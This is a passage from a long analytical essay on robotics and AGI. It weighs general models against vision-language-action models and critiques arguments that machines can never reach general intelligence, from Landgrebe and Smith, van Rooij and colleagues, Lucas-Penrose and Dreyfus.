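People who favour general models expect them to keep getting better at robotics as a side effect of their general improvement. With the same harness, Opus 4.5 succeeded in 35.2 per cent of attempts on RoboLab and Opus 5.5 in 82.8 per cent. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) argues that specialized models, by contrast, remain tied to the situations in their training data. Bagherieh and colleagues accept that their system is too slow to be practical, but they would rather speed up a capable system than try to make a fast one reliable.

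On the other side, 易玉琴 argues that knowing how to pick up a cup is different from doing it, because the robot has to manage contact, force and slipping from moment to moment. A score in simulation is also weak evidence of reliability in a factory. Google has some of the strongest general models and still released a new VLA, Gemini Robotics 2.5, the day after Fable 5.2 came out. The release shows that Google expects to need VLAs for now, though it has spent years on them and may be slow to give them up.

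The dispute is largely about why general models fail at physical work. If they are merely slow, faster chips will fix the problem and specialized models are a stopgap. If they lack a physical skill that only robot data can teach, faster chips won't help. A trial on real robots could tell these apart by giving the same arms and cameras to a general model, a VLA and a pair of the two. RoboDojo already includes 18 real tasks that researchers can run remotely on standardized robots, which would be a reasonable place to start. The trial would need three kinds of task:

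| Kind of task | Example | Likely reason if the general model fails |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar, with nothing moving by itself | Getting a wide bowl onto a plate | Its reasoning does not carry over to physical objects |
| Delicate contact, with no time limit | Pushing a stiff plug into a socket | It lacks physical skill |
| Moving or slipping objects | Stopping a bottle that is rolling off a table | It may only be too slow |

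Apple's trials mostly covered the first kind, and the general model did very well. The plug test would be the most informative. If the pair clearly beat the general model at it, even when the general model had unlimited time to think, the VLA would be adding skill, and companies would still need to record physical work. If the two did equally well with the plug and the pair won only with the rolling bottle, the VLA would mainly be adding speed. Researchers could check this by running the general model at several speeds to see whether it stopped more bottles as it got faster.

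## The argument that intelligence cannot be modelled mathematically

Supporters of general models and supporters of VLAs disagree about which kind of trained system will do physical work, but both expect one to succeed. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Landgrebe and Smith (2025) argue that no computer will ever have general intelligence, with or without a body, because nobody can obtain the mathematical models it would need. Their argument does not depend on computers being too slow or engineers needing more time. Jobst Landgrebe founded a German AI company, and Barry Smith is a philosopher at the University at Buffalo. Their book first appeared in 2022, and they answered objections to it in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (October 2026).

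### From complex systems to impossibility

Landgrebe and Smith distinguish logic systems, whose behaviour explicit equations can capture, from complex systems, which include the weather, economies and all living things. They count a nuclear reactor as a logic system while it runs normally and as a complex one once it goes out of control. In its strongest form, their argument runs as follows:

1. A computer can only run algorithms, and every algorithm implements a mathematical model.
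2. Human intelligence comes from a complex system, the human organism in its natural and social surroundings.
3. Mathematics can model a complex system only partly, approximately and for limited purposes.
4. General intelligence depends on the working of the whole system, so a partial model cannot reproduce it.
5. Therefore no computer will have general intelligence.

Landgrebe and Smith support the fourth step by pointing to drugs and psychiatric illness, which can seriously impair thinking by disturbing only part of the brain's activity.

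Simon (2023), a philosopher at the Université de Montréal who reviewed the first edition in the journal *Dialectica*, lists seven features by which they recognize a complex system:

| Feature | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Evolutionary character | Parts come and go, and the system's boundaries can shift |
| Element-dependent interactions | Different kinds of part affect each other differently, as molecules do in a cell |
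| Force overlay | Several basic physical forces act at once |
| Non-ergodicity | Averaging over the system's possible states does not predict its course |
| Drivenness | A steady supply of energy keeps the system from settling down |
| Context dependence | The border between the system and its surroundings keeps changing |
| Chaos | Tiny differences at the start can grow into large ones |

Landgrebe and Smith accept that partial models can be useful. In *Why machines do not understand* (2023), they compare a computer's imitation of the mind to a weather forecast, which captures only part of the weather. In their view, language models are also partial models, good enough to produce mostly correct syntax.

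An earlier version of the argument concerned only conversation. In *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, Landgrebe and Smith (2019) argued that AGI requires human-like dialogue and that such dialogue cannot be modelled mathematically. They have also argued that conversations can go in too many directions for any training set to cover. If every remark had 1,000 plausible replies, four successive replies would allow a trillion different conversations. But a huge number of cases does not prevent learning if the cases follow a pattern. A child who has learned column addition can add any two 20-digit numbers, although there are about 10⁴⁰ such pairs.

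Reviewers disagree about the book. Its publisher quotes the philosopher Robert Hanna, who calls the second edition "formally airtight". The anonymous reader who wrote Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023) thought the first edition drew very strong conclusions from "strong but leaky propositions". According to University at Buffalo's *Cosmos+Taxis publishes symposium on the work of Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith*, more than eighteen people contributed to a journal symposium about the book.

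### Ergodicity and a losing gamble

Of the seven features, the 2026 paper relies most on non-ergodicity. A process is ergodic, with respect to some quantity, if following one case for a very long time gives the same average as looking at a great many cases at once. For a quantity X that changes over time,

lim (T → ∞) (1/T) × ∫₀ᵀ X(t) dt = E[X].

The left side is the average along one course of events. The right side, the expected value, is the average over all possible courses, weighted by their probabilities. If one person rolls a fair die for years, the average roll approaches 3.5, and so does the average when each person in a huge crowd rolls once.

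Suppose a bag holds equal numbers of two-headed and two-tailed coins, and each person in a crowd draws one and keeps it. Across the crowd, half of all tosses come up heads. But each person always tosses heads or always tosses tails, so nobody's own average matches the crowd's. This process is non-ergodic because it has two separate parts, and someone who starts in one never reaches the other.

Landgrebe and Smith's own example is a gamble from Peters (2019), in *The Ergodicity Problem in Economics*. A player tosses a fair coin again and again. Heads multiplies the player's whole wealth by 1.5 and tails multiplies it by 0.6. The expected factor per round is

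E[r] = ½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05,

which looks like a gain of 5 per cent. But one head and one tail, in either order, turn £100 into £90. Over many rounds heads and tails come up about equally often, so the typical growth factor per round is the geometric mean,

g = √(1.5 × 0.6) = √0.9 ≈ 0.949,

a loss of about 5 per cent.

After two rounds, a player who started with £100 has £225, £90, £90 or £36, with equal probability. The mean is £110.25, which matches the expected factor, but three of the four outcomes are losses. After 100 rounds the expected wealth is about £13,150, while a player with 50 heads and 50 tails has 52 pence. Only about 14 per cent of players are ahead by then, and a few extremely lucky ones account for most of the average.

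The gamble is non-ergodic, but it is easy to model. Peters and Gell-Mann (2014), in *Evaluating gambles using dynamics*, showed that although wealth is not ergodic, changes in its logarithm are. The average change per round is

½ × ln 1.5 + ½ × ln 0.6 ≈ −0.053,

and e to the power −0.053 gives back the factor 0.949. A player can even use the logarithm to make money. *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* (2019) explains that, in gambles of this type, maximizing the expected logarithm of wealth gives the fastest growth over time. Suppose the rules let the player stake only a fraction s of the money each round. The typical growth factor is then

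g(s) = √((1 + 0.5s) × (1 − 0.4s)),

which is highest at s = 0.25, where it is about 1.006. By staking a quarter of the money each time, the player turns a typical loss of 5 per cent into a gain of 0.6 per cent. A few lines of code can do this calculation.

Landgrebe and Smith anticipate the objection and warn that the example does not generalize to real complex systems, which lack such regularities. They may be right, but then the gamble cannot support their claim that mathematics fails on non-ergodic processes. It supports only the smaller point that an average over many cases can badly mislead us about any one of them. For example, a robot that always succeeds in half of all homes and always fails in the rest has an average success rate of 50 per cent, but its success rate in any one home is either 100 per cent or zero.

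### From averages to training data

Landgrebe and Smith connect ergodicity to machine learning through a quantity called empirical risk, a model's average error on its n examples:

R̂(f) = (1/n) × Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ).

For a laundry robot, xᵢ is a camera image, yᵢ is the movement a person made at that moment, f is the policy and ℓ measures the error. A buyer cares more about the true risk, the expected error in the situations the robot will meet:

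R(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from the distribution D.

If the examples and the future situations come from the same distribution D, a low error on examples held back from training is good evidence of a low error later. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life never meets this condition. They say that people and their surroundings are non-ergodic, so a system in use will always face some situations that the training distribution lacks. A low error in training then does not guarantee a low error later, and collecting more data does not help, because the world will have changed again.

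A robot can fail far more often when the objects it handles change, even if the robot itself does not. For example, a robot that fails on 1 per cent of familiar shirts and 60 per cent of unfamiliar ones will fail about 4 per cent of the time overall if 5 per cent of the shirts it handles are unfamiliar. If fashions change and half the shirts are unfamiliar, the same robot will fail about 30 per cent of the time.

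However, distribution shift does not follow from non-ergodicity. The odds in the gamble never change, so someone who has watched 1,000 rounds can estimate the two multipliers and their probabilities and rely on those estimates for the next 1,000. Shifts can also happen without non-ergodicity. For example, a robot trained only by day faces a shift at nightfall, even if conditions by day and by night are each regular.

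Mathematicians have also studied learning from non-ergodic data. *Predictive PAC Learning and Process Decompositions* (2013) deals with mixtures of ergodic processes, such as the bag of coins, and points out that only the process in which the learner is "stuck" matters. Someone holding a two-headed coin needs to predict only that coin. *On Learnability under General Stochastic Processes* (2020) includes cases in which the best possible prediction rule depends on which process chance has selected. These results have conditions that daily life may not meet, but they show that non-ergodicity alone does not make learning impossible.

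Landgrebe and Smith's conclusion requires the stronger premise that the world changes so thoroughly that nothing a machine learned from the past is an adequate guide. They do not establish this, and everyday experience counts against it. Next year's shirts will look different, but cloth will still bend and fall when someone lets go of it. A machine can also succeed without a guarantee that it will. Most experienced cooks manage in an unfamiliar kitchen, though nobody can guarantee it beforehand.

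### Universal approximation

One standard reply to Landgrebe and Smith relies on a theorem about what neural networks can represent. Take any continuous function f on a closed and bounded set K, and any margin of error ε above zero. However small ε is, there is a network g for which

|f(x) − g(x)| < ε for every x in K, where g(x) = C · σ(Ax + b).

A, b and C are the network's parameters, and σ is a fixed, continuous, non-polynomial function. If intelligent behaviour is a function from what a person senses to what they do, a large enough network could apparently approximate it to any desired accuracy.

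For example, with a common choice of σ, the graph of such a network's output is made of straight pieces. Five pieces can approximate x² between 0 and 1 with an error of at most 0.01, and more pieces reduce the error further.

Landgrebe and Smith accept the theorem but argue that it has three limits. First, training on finite data may never find the suitable parameters, even though they exist. Second, the theorem covers only a bounded range, and real situations keep arising outside any fixed range. Beyond 1, for example, the five-piece network continues its last straight line, so at x = 3 it gives 4.6 instead of 9. Third, the theorem assumes a stable function to approximate, and they doubt that intelligent behaviour is one.

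The points about training and range are correct, so the theorem does not prove that AGI is possible. The point about stability is weaker, because the input to a fixed function can include what has just happened. For example, a language model's answer to "8 →" depends on the examples before it, but the function from the whole prompt to the answer stays the same. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that a fixed function can adapt only in the ways it already contains. But they would then have to show that people adapt in ways no such function can, and non-ergodicity does not show that.

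### Simulating a brain from its physics

Another reply starts from physics. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proposed in the 1930s that a simple idealized computer, the Turing machine, can calculate anything a person can calculate by following a mechanical procedure. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch extended this idea to nature. According to the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, a universal computer can perfectly simulate every physical system that needs only finite means. Deutsch had a quantum computer in mind, because ordinary computers cannot perfectly simulate quantum systems. If the brain is such a physical system, a quantum computer could in principle simulate it.

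The simulation would follow the equation

ψ(t) = U(t) ψ(0), with U(t) = exp(−iHt/ħ),

where ψ(0) is the system's state at the start, H is the Hamiltonian, which describes its energy, and ħ is a constant of nature. For an isolated system, H and ψ(0) together determine every later state.

Landgrebe and Smith reply that the principle is a conjecture and that, even if it is true, nobody could fill in the equation. They estimate that a brain has about 10²⁶ interacting particles, and it constantly exchanges energy and information with its surroundings. The reviewer at Astral Codex Ten gives the supporting example of a roundworm with only 302 neurons, whose behaviour researchers still could not model in 2023, although they had mapped every connection between the neurons.

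They add that even an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only one course of a non-ergodic system and could not predict the open world around it. This standard is too strict, because a person cannot predict the open world either, and a simulation that did as well as the person would be just as intelligent. Their practical objection is much stronger, but the companies building general-purpose robots do not plan to simulate a brain particle by particle.

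Landgrebe and Smith call their position a strict form of materialism, with no soul or other non-physical ingredient of thought. They deny only that anyone can obtain the mathematical models, which makes the word "impossible" harder to justify. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, distinguishes the claim that no currently known mathematics can model complex systems from the claim that no mathematics ever could. Only the second would justify "never". Turing proved a result of that strength when he derived a contradiction from the assumption that some program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Rapaport finds no comparable proof in the book.

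In University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will "never" rule the world* (2022), Smith says that modelling intelligence would take a mathematical revolution more significant than the invention of calculus. He and Landgrebe appeal to physicists such as Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, who they say ruled out such an advance. Rapaport answers that early humans could not have imagined calculus, yet their descendants invented it. The 2026 paper refers to the "in-practice unobtainability" of the models but still concludes that no machine will ever achieve AGI.

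### Whether a machine has to model a person

The argument also depends on two meanings of "model". Every program is a mathematical model in the loose sense that it carries out some mathematics. Landgrebe and Smith use a stricter sense when they consider it impossible to obtain an adequate model of a human being or another complex system. But a pocket calculator can do an accountant's arithmetic without containing a model of the accountant. Their conclusion therefore follows only if a machine has to reproduce the human system to match human competence.

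Rapaport quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin as saying that people can fly even though they still don't understand feathers. Simon makes a related distinction between copying an individual and producing another thing of the same type. Meteorologists may never predict exactly where one hurricane will come ashore, but they can build models that behave like hurricanes in general. Similarly, engineers might build something with human-level intelligence without copying any actual person. Simon adds that they have to match human intelligence, but not necessarily human complexity.

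Landgrebe and Smith reject the suggestion that they demand a perfect copy. They say that mathematics cannot model even a parrot dealing with a new situation at the first attempt, and that engineers therefore have no idea how to build even a rough imitation. They would probably also repeat that intelligence depends on the whole organism, as the effects of drugs show. But those effects show only how human intelligence works, just as a bird flying badly with damaged feathers does not show that aeroplanes need feathers.

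Landgrebe and Smith's other answer is that engineers can build a device to a specification only if they have a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour. Yet engineers often build things they cannot fully analyse. Rapaport cites steam engines, which Landgrebe and Smith count among the systems that mathematics cannot exactly describe. Trained systems are an even clearer case, since nobody writes the rules they follow. As a result, developers are uncertain how these systems will behave in cases they did not test. The Astral Codex Ten reviewer suggests that the argument might therefore work better against formal safety guarantees than against machine intelligence.

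### Brains learn from limited experience too

People also learn from a finite past in a world that keeps changing. If that makes competence impossible, the argument rules out human intelligence too. Simon presents the problem as a dilemma. If people can cope with complex systems such as hurricanes, they do so with flawed approximations, including computer models, so flawed approximations are enough. If people cannot cope with such systems, a machine does not need to cope with them to match people.

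Landgrebe and Smith answer that the brain is a complex system and does not run a mathematical model. They define intelligence as the ability to respond suitably to non-ergodic events "without any preparation", which they say the brain can do. In their view, the limit they describe does not apply to brains because it is a limit on models.

This keeps the argument from being self-refuting, but it weakens the part about training data. The gap between past and future distributions is a problem for any learner, whatever it is made of. Someone who has folded 500 shirts has no mathematical guarantee about the next one. Evolution gave people a head start, but natural selection could also work only on past environments. If people do well despite the gap, the gap alone cannot show that machines must fail. Landgrebe and Smith have to explain what a living brain does that a trained system could not,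 and saying that the brain is complex does not explain this.

They also argue, in a passage Rapaport quotes, that any approximation of a complex system will "deviate exponentially from reality". This is true of long forecasts of chaotic systems. If the error in a robot's estimate of a shirt's position doubles every second, an error of 1 millimetre grows to about a metre in ten seconds. But a robot that looks again 50 times a second has to predict only the next fiftieth of a second, during which an error of 1 millimetre grows to about 1.014 millimetres. It can handle the shirt without knowing where the shirt will be in ten seconds. A defender of the argument can fairly reply that fresh images do not help a robot decide what to do when the situation changes in kind, such as when a guest bursts into tears while the robot is clearing the table.

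Simon also questions whether only living things are complex in the relevant sense. In the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by a few simple rules, the patterns that develop may have all seven features when viewed from inside the simulation. Neural networks are non-ergodic during training, since gradient descent can get stuck in different places depending on where it starts. Landgrebe and Smith reply that a machine can produce output resembling that of a complex system and still be a logic system.

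That difference matters a great deal for some things, such as storms, because a simulated storm doesn't make anything wet. But a simulated addition gives a real sum, and Rapaport argues that thinking may be like addition because it consists of processing information. The book's definition of AGI, which the Astral Codex Ten reviewer quotes, favours Rapaport's side. It includes any AI that can cope with the problems in people's surroundings about as well as people do, so even a logic system would qualify if it coped well enough.

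### Proofs, robots and material absent from training

The 2026 paper ends with a prediction that experiments can test. Landgrebe and Smith expect that suitable tests, with non-ergodic data held back from training and constantly renewed, will show that machines cannot cope with "token sequences that are absent from their training material". (They distrust most existing benchmarks because models may have seen the answers.)

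Taken literally, the prediction was already false when it was made. GPT-3 had worked out sums absent from its training data. Within two months of the paper's publication, Claude had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis and settled the invariant subspace problem. Among robots, GEN-1.5 had used a dustpan in a way that its developers could not find in its training data.

A defender would say that the prediction concerns new *kinds* of situation, not just new sequences of tokens, since almost every long sentence is a new sequence. On that reading, mathematics is a poor test because its rules do not change. A valid step in a proof stays valid whatever anyone does next, which makes mathematics very unlike a complex system. The robots succeeded mostly at short tasks on tables where little moved by itself, and many of these tasks combined familiar movements in a new way. π0.7 needed a person to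 coach it through using the air fryer. None of these machines has had to run a household for a year while the people in it changed their plans, fell ill or argued, so Landgrebe and Smith can still maintain that no machine will ever be able to do so.

This defence, however, would make Landgrebe and Smith's argument impossible to refute with evidence. They have denied that a Go program is intelligent because it cannot find new solutions to problems it has not encountered before. Claude's answer to the invariant subspace problem was such a solution. If they now reply that the problem belonged to a logic system all along, they could say the same after any future success.

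Landgrebe and Smith could avoid this by naming in advance a task they consider truly complex and a standard of success. For example, a robot might have to run a family's kitchen for a year as well as a newly hired cook. Success would be strong evidence against their thesis. Failure by today's robots would not prove the thesis, because, as Landgrebe and Smith say about benchmarks, the failure of particular systems cannot show that no machine will ever succeed.

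## Arguments from computational limits and from unwritten skill

Landgrebe and Smith argue that nobody can obtain a mathematical model of human intelligence. Unlike them, the cognitive scientists van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) assume in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* that human thought is a form of computation, and therefore that a program with human-like intelligence must exist. But they argue that machine learning could never find it because the search would take too long.

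### A search that takes too long

Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some program can solve it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of n, the size of the input. A program that needs n² steps takes 10,000 steps on an input of size 100. If it needs 2ⁿ steps, the same input takes about 10³⁰ steps, which would take a computer that performs a billion steps a second about 40 trillion years.

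Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has perfect data and every method of machine learning, including those nobody has invented yet. Ingenia can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution D. Each example pairs a situation s with something a person might do in it. Her task, which they call AI-by-Learning, is to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, for which

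Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n), with s drawn from D.

B is the set of all possible behaviours, B_s is the set of behaviours people might show in situation s, and n is the number of bits needed to describe a situation. The fraction is the success rate of random guessing. If people might show any of 4 behaviours out of 1,000, guessing succeeds 0.4 per cent of the time, and Ingenia's program has to beat that rate by the margin ε(n).

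The margin can be tiny, as long as it does not shrink faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. With n = 100, a margin of 1/n² is a hundredth of a percentage point. Ingenia does not have to succeed every time she trains a program, only with a probability that meets the same condition. Van Rooij and colleagues make the task this easy on purpose, because they reason that if Ingenia's version is intractable, the real one must be at least as hard.

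Their proof works by contradiction and uses a second problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. The input is a supply of examples, each a string of n bits labelled 0 or 1. It comes with a promise that either some short, fast program predicts every label correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to find out which is true. A theorem that Shuichi Hirahara published in 2022 implies that this problem is intractable.

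Now suppose that Ingenia had a fast learning method. Anyone could use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance:

1. Give the method some of the examples, with the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, and let it produce a program.
2. Count how many new examples the program labels correctly.
3. Repeat this several times, since the method may fail on any one run, and keep the best program.
4. If the best program clearly beats a coin toss, a perfect program exists. If not, none does.

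For example, if the best program labels 5,600 of 10,000 new examples correctly, luck is an implausible explanation, because random guessing would rarely get more than 5,150 right. Every step is fast, so the whole procedure would solve an intractable problem quickly. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that no such learning method can exist, and call this result the Ingenia Theorem.

The theorem depends on the unproved assumption that at least one problem in NP lies outside BPP, written NP ⊄ BPP. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and BPP is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly using random numbers, with a small chance of error. Hirahara showed that problems like Perfect-vs-Chance are NP-hard, meaning that a fast method for any one of them would yield fast methods for everything in NP. This makes them intractable only if NP ⊄ BPP. Guerzhoy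 (2026) points out in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* that most computer scientists believe this and the related conjecture P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved either.

Van Rooij and colleagues infer that any AI system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy", which seems human-like in easy tests but differs from people in an enormous number of situations. They add that engineers cannot avoid this limit by building human abilities one at a time, because a fast way to build and join the parts would also be a fast way to build the whole. In ScienceBlog's *Team claims human-level AI is impossible — ever*, Guest goes further than the paper and predicts that there will "never be enough computing power" to create AGI with machine learning.

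### A proof about arbitrary data

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, traces the main flaw to the symbol D, which means the distribution of human behaviour in the story about Ingenia but any distribution that a program can sample quickly in the proof. Ingenia's method only has to work on human behaviour, so it might fail completely on the strings and labels of Perfect-vs-Chance. It would then not solve the intractable problem, and there would be no contradiction. The theorem does establish that no fast method can learn every pattern that a fast program could produce, a result computer scientists have widely accepted since the 1980s.

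Guerzhoy shows how much the flaw matters by replacing human behaviour with the labels of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Because the proof uses no facts about people, it would also "prove" that a machine cannot learn to classify those photographs, although a neural network learned to do so in 2012. It would even "prove" that learning whether a picture is brighter or darker than mid-grey is intractable, although a program only has to average the pixels and find the threshold.

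Human behaviour is far from arbitrary. Chess players make legal moves, and people mostly speak in grammatical sentences. To repair the proof, someone would have to define human-like behaviour mathematically, which nobody has done, and then show that this particular distribution is hard to learn. The claim that Ingenia's task is easier than the real one also fails, because van Rooij and colleagues made the data cleaner but also required the method to work for any distribution.

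A problem can be hard in general even though most of the cases that matter are easy. Solving a satisfiability (SAT) puzzle means setting each variable to true or false so that together they meet every condition on a list, such as "A or B or not C". A puzzle with 100 variables has about 10³⁰ combinations. SAT is NP-hard, so probably no program can solve every large puzzle quickly.

But Guerzhoy notes that the puzzles are easy when each condition mentions only two variables. If A is false, the condition "A or B" forces B to be true, which may in turn force C to be false. A program can set A to false and follow the chain. If it reaches a contradiction, it tries setting A to true, and if that also fails, the puzzle has no solution. Otherwise it keeps the values it has found and moves on to the next free variable, so it never has to search all the combinations. Many puzzles with longer conditions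 are also easy in practice, and engineers routinely use SAT programs to check chip designs with huge numbers of variables. Learning human behaviour could likewise be an easy case of a problem that is hard in general.

*10 quick takes about AGI* denies that complexity theory has any practical bearing on the limits of AI. That is too strong, since a proof that typical human situations are hard to learn would matter a great deal. Still, methods have often worked better in practice than worst-case theory suggests. *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, credits AI and other advances with already delivering "most of the good implications of P=NP", although the hard problems remain hard in general.

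### No free lunch, and why learners need a bias

A repaired proof would also have to deal with the assumptions that every learning method makes about its data. The no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert proved in a standard form in 1996, shows why such assumptions are unavoidable. Take any two learning methods, A₁ and A₂, and give them the same examples. Then

Σ E(A₁, f) = Σ E(A₂, f), summed over every possible rule f that fits the examples,

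where E is a method's expected error on inputs it has not seen. Averaged over all possible rules, no method does better than any other, or better than guessing.

For example, three switches that control a lamp have eight possible settings. Suppose a learner has seen whether the lamp is on in six of them. The other two settings could have four combinations of on and off. If all four are equally likely, any method of predicting them from the first six will be right, on average, for one of the two settings.

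In a real house, though, the four combinations are not equally likely, because electricians wire lamps in simple ways. A learner with an inductive bias toward simple rules, that is, a preference for them, will usually do much better than one without it. The networks that first did well on ImageNet apply the same pattern detectors to every part of a picture, so a network that has seen cats on the left can recognize one on the right. Guerzhoy acknowledges that researchers may never find a bias good enough for AGI, but points out that nobody has proved that none exists.

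He also considers a possible defence of the Ingenia Theorem. People can carry out complicated procedures with pen and paper, including encryption, so at least some human behaviour might be impossible to learn from examples. If someone encrypts messages with a secret list of random numbers, no machine can predict the results without the list. But this does not separate machines from people, because no human onlooker could predict the results either, and a machine that has the list can do the encryption.

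In his 2026 paper, Guerzhoy adds an argument from physics. The Earth produced human beings by a physical process. If producing beings with human-level language were intractable, then either P = NP or an exponentially unlikely event happened. He thinks doubting P ≠ NP would be more reasonable than believing in such luck. This is a good answer to the broad claim that creating human-level minds is "intrinsically" intractable. It offers less reassurance to an AI company, since evolution had a whole planet and billions of years.

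Guerzhoy's reply to van Rooij and colleagues appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that published their paper. Van Rooij and colleagues do not appear to have published a rejoinder. The closest thing to one is van Rooij's earlier point that the proof covers only distributions that a program can sample quickly. Guerzhoy answers that these still include distributions full of strings that no person would ever produce.

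The Ingenia Theorem therefore rules out a fast method that can learn anything, but not AGI or any method that companies use. Even a repaired proof would rule out only one route to AGI, learning to behave like people from samples of their behaviour. A system that practises and receives a reward when it succeeds has another source of information. A general-purpose robot has to get the dishes clean, but it does not have to scrub them the way a person would.

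### Gödel's theorem and the human mathematician

The philosopher John Lucas (1961) and the physicist Roger Penrose (1989, 1994) argued that human thought is not ordinary computation. *Mind, Mechanism, and Materialism* (2025) still lists their argument among the serious challenges to the idea that the mind is a computer.

They started from a theorem about formal systems that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. A formal system is a set of axioms with rules that a machine can apply to derive theorems. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. For any formal system F that includes basic arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a statement G(F) that amounts to "F cannot prove this statement". If F proved G(F), it could also prove that it had done so, which contradicts G(F). So if F is consistent, it cannot prove G(F), which means G(F) is true.

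The Lucas-Penrose argument applies this to a human mathematician:

1. Suppose that a machine can prove exactly the arithmetical truths that a certain mathematician can establish. The machine then corresponds to some formal system F.
2. The mathematician reasons consistently, so F is consistent.
3. By Gödel's theorem, F cannot prove G(F).
4. The mathematician can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G(F) is true.
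5. The mathematician can therefore establish something the machine cannot, which contradicts the first step. So no machine can match the mathematician.

The standard objection, which the philosopher Hilary Putnam raised in 1960, is that the fourth step does not follow. Gödel's reasoning shows only that G(F) is true *if* F is consistent, and F can prove that much itself. In symbols, where ⊢ means "proves", ⊬ means "does not prove" and Con(F) states that F is consistent,

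F ⊢ Con(F) → G(F), but F ⊬ Con(F).

The second half is another of Gödel's theorems and holds for every consistent F of this kind. To do better than the machine, the mathematician would have to know that F is consistent. Since F captures everything the mathematician can establish, they would have to know that their own reasoning will never lead to a contradiction.

People have no such knowledge. The logician Gottlob Frege spent years building a foundation for arithmetic and believed it was consistent until 1902, when Bertrand Russell wrote to him about a contradiction in it. Frege's system had only a handful of axioms, which he chose himself. A formal system that captured all of a person's mathematical reasoning would probably be enormous, and the person might not recognize it as a description of their own mind.

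Penrose replied that mathematicians correct their mistakes, and that the results they regard as beyond doubt are consistent. Those results may well be consistent, but a machine can also correct its mistakes, and mathematicians can believe their results are consistent without knowing it. The philosopher David Chalmers argued in 1995 that assuming we know our own reasoning to be sound leads to a contradiction, whether or not we are machines.

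The philosopher C. H. Whiteley showed in 1962 that people have similar blind spots, using the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." If Lucas asserts it, he contradicts himself. Everyone else can see that it is true and say so, but this does not make them more intelligent than Lucas. *A Non-Formulable Theorem* (2026), which applies Gödel's results to language models, also accepts that people face the same limit if their reasoning amounts to a finite formal system.

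A machine is not confined to one formal system either. If a programmer adds Con(F) to its axioms, the machine can prove G(F) in a few lines. The enlarged system has its own Gödel statement, but a person who decides to trust F is in the same position. The limit also doesn't seem to get in the way of ordinary mathematics, since Claude's proofs of the past month settled questions human mathematicians had failed to answer for decades.

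Because its fourth step fails, the argument rules out neither AGI nor any particular method of building it. If it worked, it would show that no ordinary computer could match a human mathematician in every respect, which would rule out AGI only on a strict definition. Hendrycks and colleagues require only that an AI match a well-educated adult, and most well-educated adults have never followed Gödel's proof. As Guerzhoy notes, Penrose also allows that thought may be a computation that no Turing machine can carry out, so a machine built on different physical principles might still think. The argument would also have almost no bearing on general-purpose robots, since physical tasks such as mending a tap don't require anyone to establish their own consistency.

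### Skills that nobody can write down

Manual work poses a different problem, because the people who do it well often cannot explain how. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi summed this up in 1966 with the remark that "we can know more than we can tell". One of his examples was riding a bicycle. A rider who starts to fall to the left turns the handlebars to the left, and the curve pushes the bicycle upright again. The curve that just balances a lean has the radius

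r = v² / (g × tan φ),

where v is the speed, φ is the angle of the lean and g is 9.8 metres per second squared. For a lean of 5 degrees at 5 metres per second, the radius is about 29 metres. At half that speed it is about 7 metres. Very few cyclists know the formula, and memorizing it would not keep a beginner upright.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus used this kind of observation to argue against AI, most famously in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). Many researchers of the time assumed that an expert works by applying rules, perhaps unconsciously. Dreyfus and his brother Stuart later argued that rules are mainly for beginners. A learner driver changes gear at the speeds the instructor names, while an experienced driver responds to the sound of the engine and the slope of the road without consulting any rule. The brothers warned that experts who are asked for their rules tend to repeat the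 ones they learned as beginners and no longer follow.

This was a serious problem for explicit programming. In the 1970s and 1980s, developers built "expert systems" by interviewing specialists and entering their answers as if-then rules. They could program only what the specialists could state, and each rule needed further rules about when to apply it. "Pick up the egg gently" doesn't specify how gently, and the answer changes if the egg is wet or cracked. In 2014, the economist David Autor used Polanyi's remark to explain why computers had taken over so much bookkeeping but so little cleaning.

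A learned policy avoids the difficulty because training requires examples of the skill, not an explanation of it. To train a policy to ride a bicycle, a developer could record the lean, speed and handlebar angle many times a second while a person rides. Suppose that at a certain speed the rider turns the handlebars by 2 degrees for every degree of lean. Gradient steps will then push the policy towards a factor of 2, even though the rider never knew the number and nobody programmed it in.

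By 1992 Dreyfus accepted that neural networks might escape his criticism of rules, but he doubted that they would generalize as people do unless they shared human needs and something like a human body. A network generalizes from similarities between new situations and its training data, and it may rely on the wrong similarities. For example, if everyone in the recordings folded towels on a white table and shirts on a brown one, a robot might fold according to the colour of the table. GEN-1.5 used a dustpan after training with a brush, which suggests that robots can sometimes rely on the right similarities, though Generalist AI showed the dustpan use only in selected videos.

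Dreyfus and Polanyi therefore had a strong case against the method of writing down a skill's rules by hand, and the history of expert systems largely supports it. But their point about rules is not an argument against AGI or against robots that learn from examples.

### Whether practical skill leaves usable data

Landgrebe and Smith make a newer argument about learning itself. They describe practical intelligence as an unconscious capability that dominates human behaviour and underlies cognitive intelligence. They conclude that machines can never acquire it because "no pertinent training data could ever be made available".

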